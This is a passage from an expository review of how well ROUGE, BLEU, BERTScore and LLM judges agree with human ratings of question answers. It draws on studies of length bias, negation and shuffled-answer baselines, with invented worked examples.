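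- ASQA has factual questions that can be read in several ways, so a full answer has to cover each reading.
- ANTIQUE has open questions that people asked on Yahoo! Answers.

The table gives the lowest and highest Spearman correlation with the human ratings among the seven LLMs. The last column is for GPT-4o as a judge with detailed grading instructions.

| Dataset | Rated answers | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o judge |
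|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval | 350 | 0.44 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| ASQA | 343 | −0.02 to 0.53 | 0.03 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
| ANTIQUE | 1,386 | −0.14 to 0.29 | −0.10 to 0.26 | 0.55 to 0.84 |

On WikiEval, both metrics agreed with people better than the GPT-4o judge did for all seven LLMs. On ANTIQUE, they barely agreed with people, while the judge did well. The correlations for single LLMs are imprecise, since each is based on about 50 answers for WikiEval and ASQA and about 200 for ANTIQUE. But the difference between WikiEval and ANTIQUE is too consistent to be noise, because each metric's lowest WikiEval correlation is well above its highest ANTIQUE correlation. The LLMs, metrics and rating procedure were the same, so the difference must come from the questions or their references.

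The paper also prints an "Average" row for each dataset, but some of its values don't match the means of the seven correlations, so quoting them could mislead. For WikiEval, the printed value is 0.56 for both metrics, which is close to the true means. For ANTIQUE, the printed value for BERTScore is −0.24, which can't be the mean because it is lower than the correlation for any single LLM. The actual mean is 0.02. For ROUGE-L on the same dataset, the paper prints −0.08, but the mean is 0.06. For ASQA, it prints 0.11 for ROUGE-L and 0.16 for BERTScore, but the means are 0.18 and 0.20.

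One possible explanation is that the "Average" rows show correlations calculated on the pooled answers of all seven LLMs. A pooled correlation also reflects differences between LLMs, so if the LLMs that people rated highest tended to get low BERTScores, it could be more negative than any of the separate correlations. This would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that the way researchers group the scores changes the result.

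ASQA shows that ROUGE-L can work poorly even on factual questions. Its questions have definite answers, but a good response combines several of them in a paragraph, which can be worded in many ways. ASQA also lists the short answers that a response should contain. Checking for their exact words correlated with the ratings at 0.10 to 0.57 and did better than ROUGE-L for six of the seven LLMs. The useful information was in a few specific words, but ROUGE-L gave every word the same weight.

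Length probably contributed to the poor results on ANTIQUE. Xian and colleagues sorted the answers into five equal groups by length and found that both ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers became longer, while people's ratings on ANTIQUE tended to rise. They again report negative correlations for both metrics when the ANTIQUE questions are split into six types, including requests for reasons, instructions and opinions on a debate.

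### Answers with predictable wording

Overlap metrics work best when an answer is right only if it contains certain words. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) tested questions of this kind, written by native speakers about facts well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but not abroad. Most reference answers are short noun phrases of about 20 to 35 characters, and many are names of people or places. LLMs answered freely, and two annotators used the reference to judge whether each answer was correct.

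One question asks for the name of a singer, and the reference is "Karel Kryl". Suppose that three LLMs reply:

| Candidate | Correct? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The singer is Karel Kryl | yes | 0.57 |
| The singer is Karel Gott | no | 0.29 |
| The singer is Waldemar Matuška | no | 0 |

All three get low scores, but the scores are in a sensible order because only the words that matter can match. In a 300-word explanation of how vaccines work, hundreds of other words can also match or fail to match.

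For questions without images, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.48 with the annotators' verdicts on single answers. chrF, an overlap metric that counts runs of characters instead of words, reached 0.59. It can give partial credit when a name has a different ending, which is common in Slavic languages. An LLM judge reached 0.79. For questions about a picture, ROUGE-L's correlation fell to 0.37. The overlap metrics' correlations are moderate on a task that is unusually easy for them, and because the references are short, these results are a poor guide to paragraph-length answers.

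German law exams are a more surprising success, because the answers are very long. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had people and LLMs solve exam cases, and three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. A third of the solutions came from people working alone, a third from people using AI, and a third from LLMs. The correlations with the average grade were:

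| Metric | Solutions | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 45 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 45 | 0.68 |
| BERTScore | 15 (LLMs only) | 0.59 |

Nagl and colleagues attribute the strong results for overlap metrics to the rigid form of the answers. In a German exam solution, the writer states the rule to be tested, defines its elements, applies them to the facts and draws a conclusion. A good solution therefore shares many phrases with the reference, including citations such as "§ 823 Abs. 1 BGB", a provision of the civil code. Matching words are evidence here that the writer found the right rule and followed the expected steps.

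The sample is small, so these values are rough. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.51 to 0.82 for BLEU's 0.70 and about 0.11 to 0.85 for BERTScore's 0.59. The results therefore can't show that BLEU is better than BERTScore on legal answers. BERTScore may also have been at a disadvantage because the LLMs' average solution lengths ranged from about 700 to 2,400 words, and an encoder with the usual limit of 512 tokens would have processed only the beginning of most solutions.

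Legal vocabulary alone doesn't seem to be enough for the scores to agree well with grades. Nagl and colleagues also had the LLMs answer 531 short legal questions with yes or no and a brief explanation. These answers had no human grades, so the researchers used an LLM judge, whose grades on the 45 exam solutions had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average. Over 6,365 short answers, the correlation with the judge's grades was only 0.13 for BLEU, 0.25 for ROUGE and 0.26 for BERTScore. Over 6,959 solutions to published exam cases, the correlations were 0.42, 0.52 and 0.37, respectively. The short answers had no fixed structure to follow and, at around 50 to 170 words on average, also varied less in how much they covered.

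### When nearly every answer gets a high rating

Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, found no agreement at all, even though their questions were factual. They took 50 Portuguese questions about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change, each with a scientific passage that contained the answer. Four LLMs had to answer in one short sentence, using only the passage. Native speakers rated the 200 answers from 1 to 5, with three people rating each answer. The Spearman correlations were:

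| Metric | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| BLEU | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.12 | undefined |

This is partly due to the ratings. The average correctness rating was 4.63 out of 5, so most answers were rated nearly perfect and a metric had little difference in quality to detect. The judge gave every answer 5 for clarity, so the correlation for clarity was undefined.

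The raters also disagreed with each other, with Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) ranging from 0.13 to 0.50. Averaging three raters reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. The reliability of the average is approximately 3κ/(1 + 2κ), and the square root of that is the highest correlation we could expect from a perfect metric, which here is about 0.56 to 0.87. Noisy ratings can therefore make a good metric look mediocre, but they can't by themselves reduce a strong correlation to 0.04. The judge's correlation of 0.38 for completeness also shows that the ratings contained differences a scoring method could detect.

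The remaining cause seems to be that people preferred longer answers than the instructions asked for. The references were brief, and the LLMs were told to be brief too. Sabiá-3, a model developed for Portuguese, tended to write more than the others. People gave it the highest average rating for all four qualities, but it had the lowest average score on both ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

### Whether graders use the reference

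Metrics should agree more with graders who judge an answer by comparing it with the reference, because the metrics make a similar comparison. The table lists the results for ROUGE on single answers and what the graders were shown. For the two studies that report percentages of pairs, it also gives the approximate Kendall's τ.

| Ratings | Type of question | Did graders have the reference? | Agreement with ROUGE |
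|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues, WikiEval | Factual | Yes | ρ = 0.44 to 0.75 |
| Nagl and colleagues | Legal exam cases | Yes | r = 0.68 |
| Libovický and colleagues, text questions | Names and local facts | Yes | r = 0.48 |
| Fan, Ling and colleagues, English, no ties | Reddit explanations | Yes | 57.5% (τ ≈ 0.15) |
| Xian and colleagues, ANTIQUE | Open | Yes | ρ = −0.14 to 0.29 |
| Xu and colleagues, experts | Reddit explanations | No | 58% (τ ≈ 0.16) |
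| Junqueira and Moreira, correctness | Facts in a given passage | No | ρ = 0.04 |

The scores agreed strongly with graders only when the graders had the reference, and not always then. On Reddit questions, ROUGE agreed about as often with graders who followed the reference closely as with experts who never saw it. The comparison is rough, because the two studies also used different answers and graders, but it suggests that the openness of the question affects agreement more than whether graders have the reference.

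A high correlation may also arise partly because the graders and the metric rely on the same reference. Nagl and colleagues point out that some correlation is to be expected in their study, because the reviewers' rubric was based on the reference solution that the metrics used. This is reasonable for an exam, where the reference defines what the examiner wants. But on an open question, a grader who relies on the reference may give too little credit for a correct point that it omits. The metric would do the same, so the two scores would agree even though both were too low.

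### Whole systems and single answers

Averaging over many questions often improves agreement. In Libovický and colleagues' study, ROUGE-L's correlation with people rose from 0.48 for single answers to 0.83 for whole systems on questions without images. The paper's text says that overlap metrics correlate above 0.85 with human judgments of correctness, but in its table only chrF passes that mark:

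| Metric | Spearman's ρ for systems |
|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.95 |
| chrF | 0.87 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 |
| BLEU | 0.73 |

BERTScore thus did slightly worse than two of the three overlap metrics. On questions about pictures, its correlation was −0.27, while ROUGE-L's was 0.76.

Each of these values is an average over six combinations of country and language, and each ranking on the text questions covers only five LLMs. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of five lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9, so 0.83 means that a metric typically made one or two such swaps. The LLMs also differed greatly in quality, with the best answering 46% of Slovak questions correctly and the worst 13%. Someone choosing between two current LLMs usually faces a much smaller difference.

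A good ranking of systems can also come from something other than the quality that the metric is supposed to measure. Nagl and colleagues ranked 12 LLMs on the published exam cases, again with an LLM judge instead of people. BLEU's ranking had a correlation of about 0.75 with the judge's, which looks respectable. But it was almost identical to a ranking by average length:

| LLM | Average words | BLEU | Judge's score (0–100) |
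|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,796 | 0.081 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,649 | 0.078 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,498 | 0.071 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,906 | 0.047 | 45.9 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1,710 | 0.042 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,570 | 0.031 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,558 | 0.039 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1,297 | 0.018 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1,122 | 0.010 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 971 | 0.006 | 35.9 |
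| Llama 4 | 709 | 0.004 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 699 | 0.004 | 44.6 |

BLEU ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge's favorite, only sixth, probably in part because of its brevity penalty, as all five LLMs ranked higher wrote longer solutions. But the scores don't depend only on length. On the 45 solutions that people graded, the overlap metrics still correlated somewhat with the grades after Nagl and colleagues controlled for length. BERTScore's ranking of the 12 LLMs was much closer to the judge's, with a correlation of 0.97, although its correlation on single solutions was only 0.37.

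Averaging also doesn't remove any bias against one style of answer, as with the extractive model on ELI5. In Junqueira and Moreira's Portuguese test, ROUGE-L ranked GPT-4o first, followed by DeepSeek, Gemini and Sabiá-3. On average, people rated Sabiá-3 the most complete and GPT-4o the least, with DeepSeek still ahead of Gemini. The two rankings have a ρ of −0.8, but four systems are too few to establish a general rule.

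## Which wrong or unhelpful answers get high scores?

The wrong answers that score highest repeat most of the reference and change a few words that matter. Suppose a candidate copies a 100-word reference but changes one word in the middle. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L both give it 99/100 = 0.99. BLEU-4 is slightly lower because it also counts matching sequences of two, three and four words, and the changed word appears in two, three and four of these, respectively. The four precisions are 99/100, 97/99, 95/98 and 93/97, so BLEU-4 is 0.97.

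When one word of an answer differs from the reference, ROUGE and BLEU scores are the same whether that word is "the" or "not". BLEU-4 does depend on the word's position. If only the last word of a 100-word answer is wrong, the error breaks one matching sequence of each length from one to four words, and BLEU-4 is 0.99. A correct answer of the same length that replaces ten widely spaced words with synonyms scores much lower, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.90 and a BLEU-4 of 0.74. BERTScore gives synonyms more credit, but changing one decisive word in a long answer barely changes its score either.

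### Small changes that make an answer false

In an invented example, someone asks, "Why did the builder sue the owner?" The reference answer is "the owner owes the builder 4000 dollars for the roof and has not paid".

| Candidate | What is wrong | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the owner owes the builder 4000 dollars for the roof and has now paid | negation lost | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
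| the owner owes the builder 9000 dollars for the roof and has not paid | number | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| the owner owes the plumber 4000 dollars for the roof and has not paid | person | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| the builder owes the owner 4000 dollars for the roof and has not paid | roles swapped | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| the owner owes the builder 4000 dollars for the roof and has not paid or returned his tools | invented addition | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
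| the builder sued the owner because of a dispute about the roof | no real answer | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0 |
| he was never given the money for his work on the house | nothing | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |

Every wrong answer gets a higher ROUGE score than the correct one in the last row. Even the candidate that does little more than restate the question scores twice as high on ROUGE-1 as the correct answer.

Hanna and Bojar measured how often BERTScore makes this kind of mistake in translation. They used German sentences with two correct English translations and one or two wrong ones. With one correct translation as the reference, a metric had to score the other correct one above every wrong one. BERTScore did this for 75.5% of the sentences and BLEU for 36.2%. Random scores would have done it for about 38%, because 71% of the sentences had two wrong translations and the rest had one. In one example, the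 correct translations are "I focused" and "I've been concentrating". If the second is the reference, the wrong translation "I've focused me" shares more words with it than "I focused" does.

BERTScore succeeded on only 42.9% of the sentences that tested function words (small grammatical words). That figure is very rough because some categories had as few as five sentences.

**Negation.** The first wrong answer about the builder reverses the claim about payment by changing one letter, from "not" to "now". *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes an earlier test of 20 sentence pairs in which BERTScore rated sentences and their negations as highly similar. The paper's own work is on BLEURT, a related metric that uses a BERT model trained to predict human ratings. One version, BLEURT-20, gave 0.67 to a sentence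 that paraphrased its reference but also negated it.

They then built a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs, half negations and half paraphrases. They used most of it, along with rated translations, to retrain a small version of BLEURT, and tested the result, NegBLEURT, on translations with deliberate errors. The table shows how far each error lowered the scores. The two metrics may use their scales differently, so the drops are best compared within each column.

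| Error | Severity | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | critical | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | critical | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Name replaced | critical | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Number replaced | critical | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Word misspelled | minor | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Punctuation added | minor | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Retraining largely solved the problem with negation. But a wrong number still lowered the score no more than an extra punctuation mark did, and much less than a spelling mistake. Training a metric to penalize one kind of false statement doesn't necessarily make it penalize others.

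He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested BERTScore, BLEU, ROUGE and several newer metrics on 18 kinds of error, including negated sentences and swapped names, nouns or verbs. They took two human versions of the same translation or summary, used one as the reference, and added errors to the other step by step. A metric passed a test if its average score kept falling as the errors increased. In one example, a woman goes to an office in Boston and talks to her staff about Paris. Swapping the names moves the office to Paris and makes Boston the topic.

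A metric passed a test if its average score fell, however slightly. The metrics passed most of the tests, and BLEU passed all of them on translations. A metric whose average fell from 0.300 to 0.299 for negated summaries would pass but be useless for detecting a negated answer. The researchers tested ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L but not ROUGE-1, which can't pass a test that only swaps words because swapping doesn't change how often each word appears. BERTScore does better on swaps, but the PAWS test showed that it still fails to distinguish many of them from real paraphrases.

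He and colleagues also had a program search for damaging changes that don't lower BERTScore. At each step, it tried deleting or replacing every word and kept the change that scored highest. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised BERTScore by 0.28%, and changing "He thinks" to "They thinks" raised it by 0.17%. These examples are hand-picked, and when the researchers turned the patterns into general rules and applied them to the whole test set, the changes did not reliably avoid a lower score. So a wrong number can go unpenalized in a particular answer even if wrong numbers lower the score on average.

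### Additions, omissions and answers to another question

An invented claim lowers ROUGE F1 and BLEU by adding words that don't match the reference, but a true claim with as many unmatched words lowers them by the same amount. A candidate that copies a 100-word reference and adds a false ten-word sentence with no matches gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.95 and a BLEU-4 of 0.91. It would get the same scores if the added sentence were true and useful.

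Recall doesn't penalize added text. He et al. submitted entire news articles as summaries of themselves. BERTScore recall rose from 0.27 for the human summaries to 0.33 for the copied articles, while precision fell from 0.18 to −0.18 and F1 from 0.22 to 0.07. F1 therefore gives some protection against heavy padding, but a single false sentence in a long answer lowers it only slightly.

Leaving things out can even raise F1. Suppose the reference and the candidate both have 40 words, and 12 of the matches are in the candidate's first half and three in its second:

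| | Full candidate | First half only |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 15 | 12 |
| Precision | 15/40 = 0.38 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Recall | 15/40 = 0.38 | 12/40 = 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Deleting the second half of the answer raises the score, even if that half contains the warning the reader most needs. Similarly, when He and colleagues cut words from the end of news summaries, BERTScore's precision rose enough to cancel the fall in recall, so its F1 didn't fall. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L also failed this test. The metrics probably failed because different people's summaries of the same article are most alike at the beginning. All the metrics passed when the texts were single translated sentences, where the two human versions were nearly identical and any missing word was a clear loss.

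Unhelpful answers can also earn points for ordinary English. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how many points an answer gets without addressing the question. Five LLMs with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered 11,528 questions from Reddit's AskReddit forum in under 50 words each. The researchers compared each answer with every direct reply to its question and kept the highest ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore values. They then shuffled the answers and compared each one with the replies to a different question.

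| Measure | Shuffled answers | Real answers, range over the five LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (0–100) | 12.3 | 16.7 to 21.8 |
| BLEU-4 (0–100) | 1.5 | 2.3 to 3.8 |
| BERTScore F1, raw (0–100) | 84.3 | 85.3 to 86.6 |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled (0–100) | 13.8 | 19.8 to 26.6 |

Real answers averaged higher than shuffled ones on every metric, so the scores partly reflect relevance. But the shuffled answers still scored 56% to 73% as high as the real ones on ROUGE-L, and their raw BERTScore was only one to two points lower. Three LLM judges separated the two groups far more clearly when they rated relevance from 1 to 5 on a sample of 1,000 questions. All three gave the shuffled answers an average of 1.2 and the real answers an average between 4.1 and 4.6.

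An evasive answer about the right subject should score higher than one shuffled in from another question, which is usually about a different subject, because the evasive answer can also match the names and nouns that any answer to the question would contain.

### Copied questions and random answers on ELI5

Krishna and colleagues tested this on long answers, using their system that had topped the KILT leaderboard for ELI5. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and then writes an answer. To interpret its ROUGE-L score, they calculated lower bounds from texts not meant to answer the question and upper bounds from answers written by people. RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems that also retrieve passages before writing.

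| Text scored | ROUGE-L, validation questions | ROUGE-L, test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer from the training data | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer to the question | 21.2 | answers hidden |
| Human answer most similar to another human answer | 26.2 | answers hidden |

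Five copies of the question beat both earlier systems on the validation questions, but beat only RAG on the test questions. A random answer to another question also beat RAG on both sets, though by only 0.1 points on the validation questions.

Copying the question gets a high score because good answers often repeat its nouns and names. Copying it several times helps further because longer texts tend to get higher ROUGE-L scores on ELI5. The extra copies can also lengthen the longest common subsequence. If the reference uses two of the question's words in the opposite order, the subsequence can include both by taking the first from one copy and the second from the next.

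A random answer lacks these advantages in content, but it has the usual length and style of a Reddit explanation. For a question about protecting electronics from solar flares, a random answer about internet "fast lanes" scored 19.4, higher than the 18.6 for a human answer that recommended sealing a metal container without gaps. A machine answer that repeatedly said how expensive the protection would be scored 24.8.

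The system's average ROUGE-L score of 24.4 was also 3.2 points higher than that of the longest human answer, which was used as an upper bound. But in 203 comparisons, volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time, and called the rest ties. They said afterwards that both answers were often fluent, but that one eventually wandered off the topic. For example, the system's explanation of why boats are white included the claim that "many boats have an airbreathing function that makes them easier to spot".

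Two things put the human answers at a disadvantage. Each human answer was compared only with the other human answers to the question, while the system's answer was compared with all of them. This probably matters little, since each question had 12 answers on average. Reddit users can also read earlier replies before writing, so they may avoid repeating them. ROUGE-L then gives a lower score to a person who adds something new, which makes it a worse measure.

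#### Answers that ignored their sources

Krishna and colleagues also replaced the system's retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. Word overlap between the answers and the originally retrieved passages also fell only slightly, from 52.3% to 51.2%, even though the system no longer saw those passages.

People hardly noticed a difference either, so ROUGE-L was not wrong about quality here. People preferred the answers written with the retrieved passages 40% of the time and those written with random passages 33% of the time. With a setting that made the system's wording more varied, they slightly preferred the answers written with random passages. The experiment shows that a good score is not evidence that an answer is based on its sources.

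The leaderboard's combined score, KILT-RL, seems to measure whether an answer used the page that the system found, but it doesn't check this. A team could combine a good search program with an unrelated text generator and still score well. The system also led on this score, with 2.4 against 1.9 for the best earlier entry.

The system could ignore its passages partly because 81% of a sample of 300 validation questions had a close paraphrase in the training data. Reusing the longest answer to the most similar training question scored 20.7 on the validation questions, more than either of the earlier retrieval systems in the table. Such an answer may be good, but its score is weak evidence of whether a system can answer new questions.

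### Newer LLMs and expert subjects

A completely wrong answer can get a typical BERTScore. *Pass or Fail?* (2026) tested LLMs on two sets of exam questions from Greek school subjects and scored their open-ended answers with BERTScore and an LLM judge. The judge gave 0 to a completely wrong mathematics answer, but BERTScore gave it 0.70, about the average for that set of questions.

The models' average BERTScores all lay between 64% and 71%, while the judge's scores varied far more. On one exam set, Llama-8B got 65.7% from BERTScore and 30.8% from the judge. On the other, Gemma-4-26B got 69.4% from BERTScore and 83.5% from the judge. The judge also overrated some incorrect answers, giving them a quarter of the marks for effort.

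In mathematics, a solution can use the right terms and still be wrong. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) asked small LLMs to solve 50 statistics problems and had people grade each solution for correctness, explanation and reasoning. In one problem, a gambler starts with $50, wins or loses $1 on each toss of a fair coin, and stops at $0 or $200. The probability of reaching $200 first is 50/200 = 0.25. One solution correctly described the game as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state, and discussed states and transitions as the reference did. But it used an irrelevant method and got 0.0519.

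The study doesn't report how BLEU or BERTScore rated that solution, or how many wrong solutions got high scores. It does report how well the metrics ordered the solutions by correctness:

| Method | Kendall's τ with human marks for correctness | Approximate share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.05 | 52% |
| BLEU | 0.11 | 56% |
| DeepSeek as a judge | 0.28 | 64% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral as a judge | 0.46 | 73% |
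| Fine-tuned LLaMA as a judge | 0.47 | 74% |

BERTScore scored the less correct solution higher in almost half of the pairs. Many of these pairs contain solutions to different problems, which makes the task harder for the metrics because some references are easier to match than others. Among solutions from a single model, BERTScore's τ for correctness ranged from −0.05 to 0.34. The judges also gave some wrong solutions high scores. For example, DeepSeek gave the gambler solution 3.5 out of 5 and called it mostly correct.

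Similarity metrics correlated only weakly with an expert's ratings of answers about botany, where the right answer is often a technical term from a given text and so might seem easier to score. Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BLEU*, fine-tuned LLMs to answer French questions about plant descriptions, and a biodiversity expert rated 100 of the answers. The Pearson correlations with the expert's accuracy ratings were 0.22 for BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore.

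One answer to a question about which organs a description mentioned left out the peduncle, the stalk that bears the flowers. It still got a ROUGE-L of 80 and a BERTScore of 0.96, slightly above the averages of 77 and 0.93 for the 100 answers. The expert took one point off for completeness and none for accuracy, so the omission was minor. Nainia and colleagues warn that high-scoring answers may contain critical mistakes, but their other two printed examples are good answers with low scores. The average accuracy rating was 4.74 out of 5, so the sample probably contained few seriously wrong answers. It is better evidence that the metrics agree weakly with expert ratings than that they give high scores to dangerous errors.

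Some researchers now report these scores without relying on them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore for its 737 free-text questions, but describes them as measures of "resemblance to the reference rather than legal validity". To measure legal quality, it averages the verdicts of two LLM judges that compare each answer with an expert's. It also has a judge rate whether the answer addresses the question, separately from whether it is correct, a distinction missing from similarity scores.

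### Do the errors average out?

Defenders of these metrics can argue, as Papineni and colleagues did for BLEU, that the score of one answer shouldn't be trusted but the errors cancel over a large test set. This is correct for random errors. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of their average over N questions is σ/√N. In the AskReddit study, the standard deviation of ROUGE-L was between 6 and 15 points, depending on the LLM, so with 11,528 questions the standard error was only about 0.06 to 0.14 points.

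Averaging over more questions doesn't reduce scoring errors that are typical of one system. If system A copies every 100-word reference but replaces a decisive word with its opposite in one answer out of five, its average ROUGE-1 is 0.998. If system B is always right but replaces ten words in each reference with synonyms, its average is 0.90. A leads by about 0.10 however many questions are used, and adding questions only makes this wrong ranking look more certain.

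Length is a common source of such errors. These are the averages for the five LLMs in the AskReddit study, from the shortest answers to the longest:

| LLM | Average words | BERTScore precision | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 86.7 | 21.1 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 86.4 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 85.2 | 18.1 |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 | 84.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 84.8 | 17.4 |

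BERTScore precision ranks the LLMs almost exactly by how short their answers are. The reference replies were also short, with a median of 17 words, and a short answer can match most of its words to one of them. Krishnappa and colleagues measured the differences in precision between LLMs with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. The largest difference was 0.63, which is usually considered medium. It fell to a negligible 0.09 after the researchers removed the effect of answer length.

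The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which LLM was best. Its LLM judges found only small differences between the five, which suggests they were about equally good. If so, a researcher using BERTScore precision would have found a clear winner where there was none, and the large sample would have made the result statistically significant.

On ELI5, longer answers got higher ROUGE-L scores. Krishna and colleagues' system wrote about 187 tokens per answer, and when they kept only the first 56, its ROUGE-L on the validation questions fell from 24.4 to 22.2. That 2.2-point drop is nearly as large as the system's 2.6-point lead on the test questions over BART, the best earlier entry. Sample answers from another BART model averaged only 59 words, so length may explain much of the lead. Researchers can't correct for length with a fixed rule, because whether longer answers score higher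 or lower depends on the metric and the references.

The human comparisons on ELI5 are the strongest evidence against the reply. The system outscored human answers on average over about 1,500 questions, so a few unlucky questions don't explain its lead. ROUGE-L consistently rewarded something the system did more than people did, such as repeating the words of the question. Krishna and colleagues found that 13.4% of the nouns, names and numbers in the system's answers came from the question, compared with 8.3% in the human answers.

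Average scores are more useful for comparing two versions of the same system that write in the same style and at the same length. Their shared writing habits raise or lower both averages by about the same amount, so the difference between the averages is less misleading. This no longer holds if one version's answers are longer, more cautious or closer to the wording of the question.

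## Why do good answers get low scores?

A good answer gets a low score when its wording, length or content differs from the reference, or when the reference itself is poor. The true medicine answer differed from its reference only in wording, but its ROUGE-1 was 0.17. The problem is older than LLMs. *Naturalness Evaluation of Natural Language Generation in Task-oriented Dialogues using BERT* (2021) cites 2018 work in which automatic metrics gave bad scores to many good responses.

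A metric can rank a worse system first because some systems lose more points on good answers than others do. Systems differ in how much they write and in how closely they follow the style of the references.

### Extra words

Suppose a 60-word answer contains the 12-word medicine reference word for word and adds 48 words about doses and side effects. Its ROUGE-1 recall is 12/12 = 1.00, its precision is 12/60 = 0.20 and its F1 is 24/72 = 0.33. BLEU-4's four precisions are 12/60, 11/59, 10/58 and 9/57, which give a score of 0.18. The added words can't raise these scores, however accurate they are, because the answer has already matched every word of the reference.

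| Length of an answer that contains the 12-word reference | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 24 words | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 60 words | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 120 words | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

An answer k times as long as its reference can't have a ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L F1 score above 2/(k + 1), whatever it contains.

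ROUGE-1 F1 can penalize extra words enough to rank a less accurate system higher. Suppose each reference has 12 words. System A always gives a correct 60-word answer that includes all 12, so it averages 0.33. System B always writes 12 words. Half the time it copies the reference and scores 1.00, and half the time it gives a wrong answer that shares six words with the reference and scores 0.50, so it averages 0.75.

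Extra words raise F1 if the share of them that produces new matches is more than half the current F1. Adding words to an answer that already scores 1.00 can only lower its score. On ELI5, where references are long and scores are around 0.20, added words raise the score if slightly more than 10% of them produce new matches. This helps explain why longer answers scored higher there, although Xian and colleagues found that scores fell with length on their datasets.

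If a paper reports only recall, padding does not lower the score. The 60-word answer gets 1.00, and so does a 600-word answer that contains the reference, or one that gives the right advice and then the opposite advice. Padding can even raise the score. Adding "this is an important question but the answer is not the same for everyone" to the true medicine answer raises its recall from 0.17 to 0.50, because "is", "but", "the" and "for" also appear in the reference. F1 also rises, from 0.17 to 0.32. Recall was a more reasonable choice for Lin's 100-word contest summaries, which left little room for padding.

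#### BERTScore and long summaries

BERTScore also penalizes extra words, but less visibly. If the 12 copied words have a similarity of 0.97 to their matches and the other 48 have 0.80, precision falls to 0.83 and F1 to 0.90. The raw F1 still looks high, but rescaling with a baseline of 0.83 gives 0.39, compared with 0.82 for the 12 words alone.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael et al., 2026) compared 39 LLMs on tasks from the German public sector. In summarization, BERTScore tended to fall as summaries became longer relative to their references (ρ = −0.37). Mistral Large 3 ranked first on factual correctness but 16th on BERTScore, and GPT-OSS 120B ranked second on factual correctness but 29th on BERTScore.

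An LLM judge calculates the factual correctness score by splitting the summary and the reference into separate claims and checking how many of each text's claims the other supports. Dalerci and colleagues found that the judge extracted about as many claims from long summaries as from short ones, so filler hardly affected the score. They conclude that the score measures whether a summary contains correct claims, not whether it is a good summary. BERTScore's penalty may therefore be partly deserved, since a civil servant who asks for a summary usually wants a short one.

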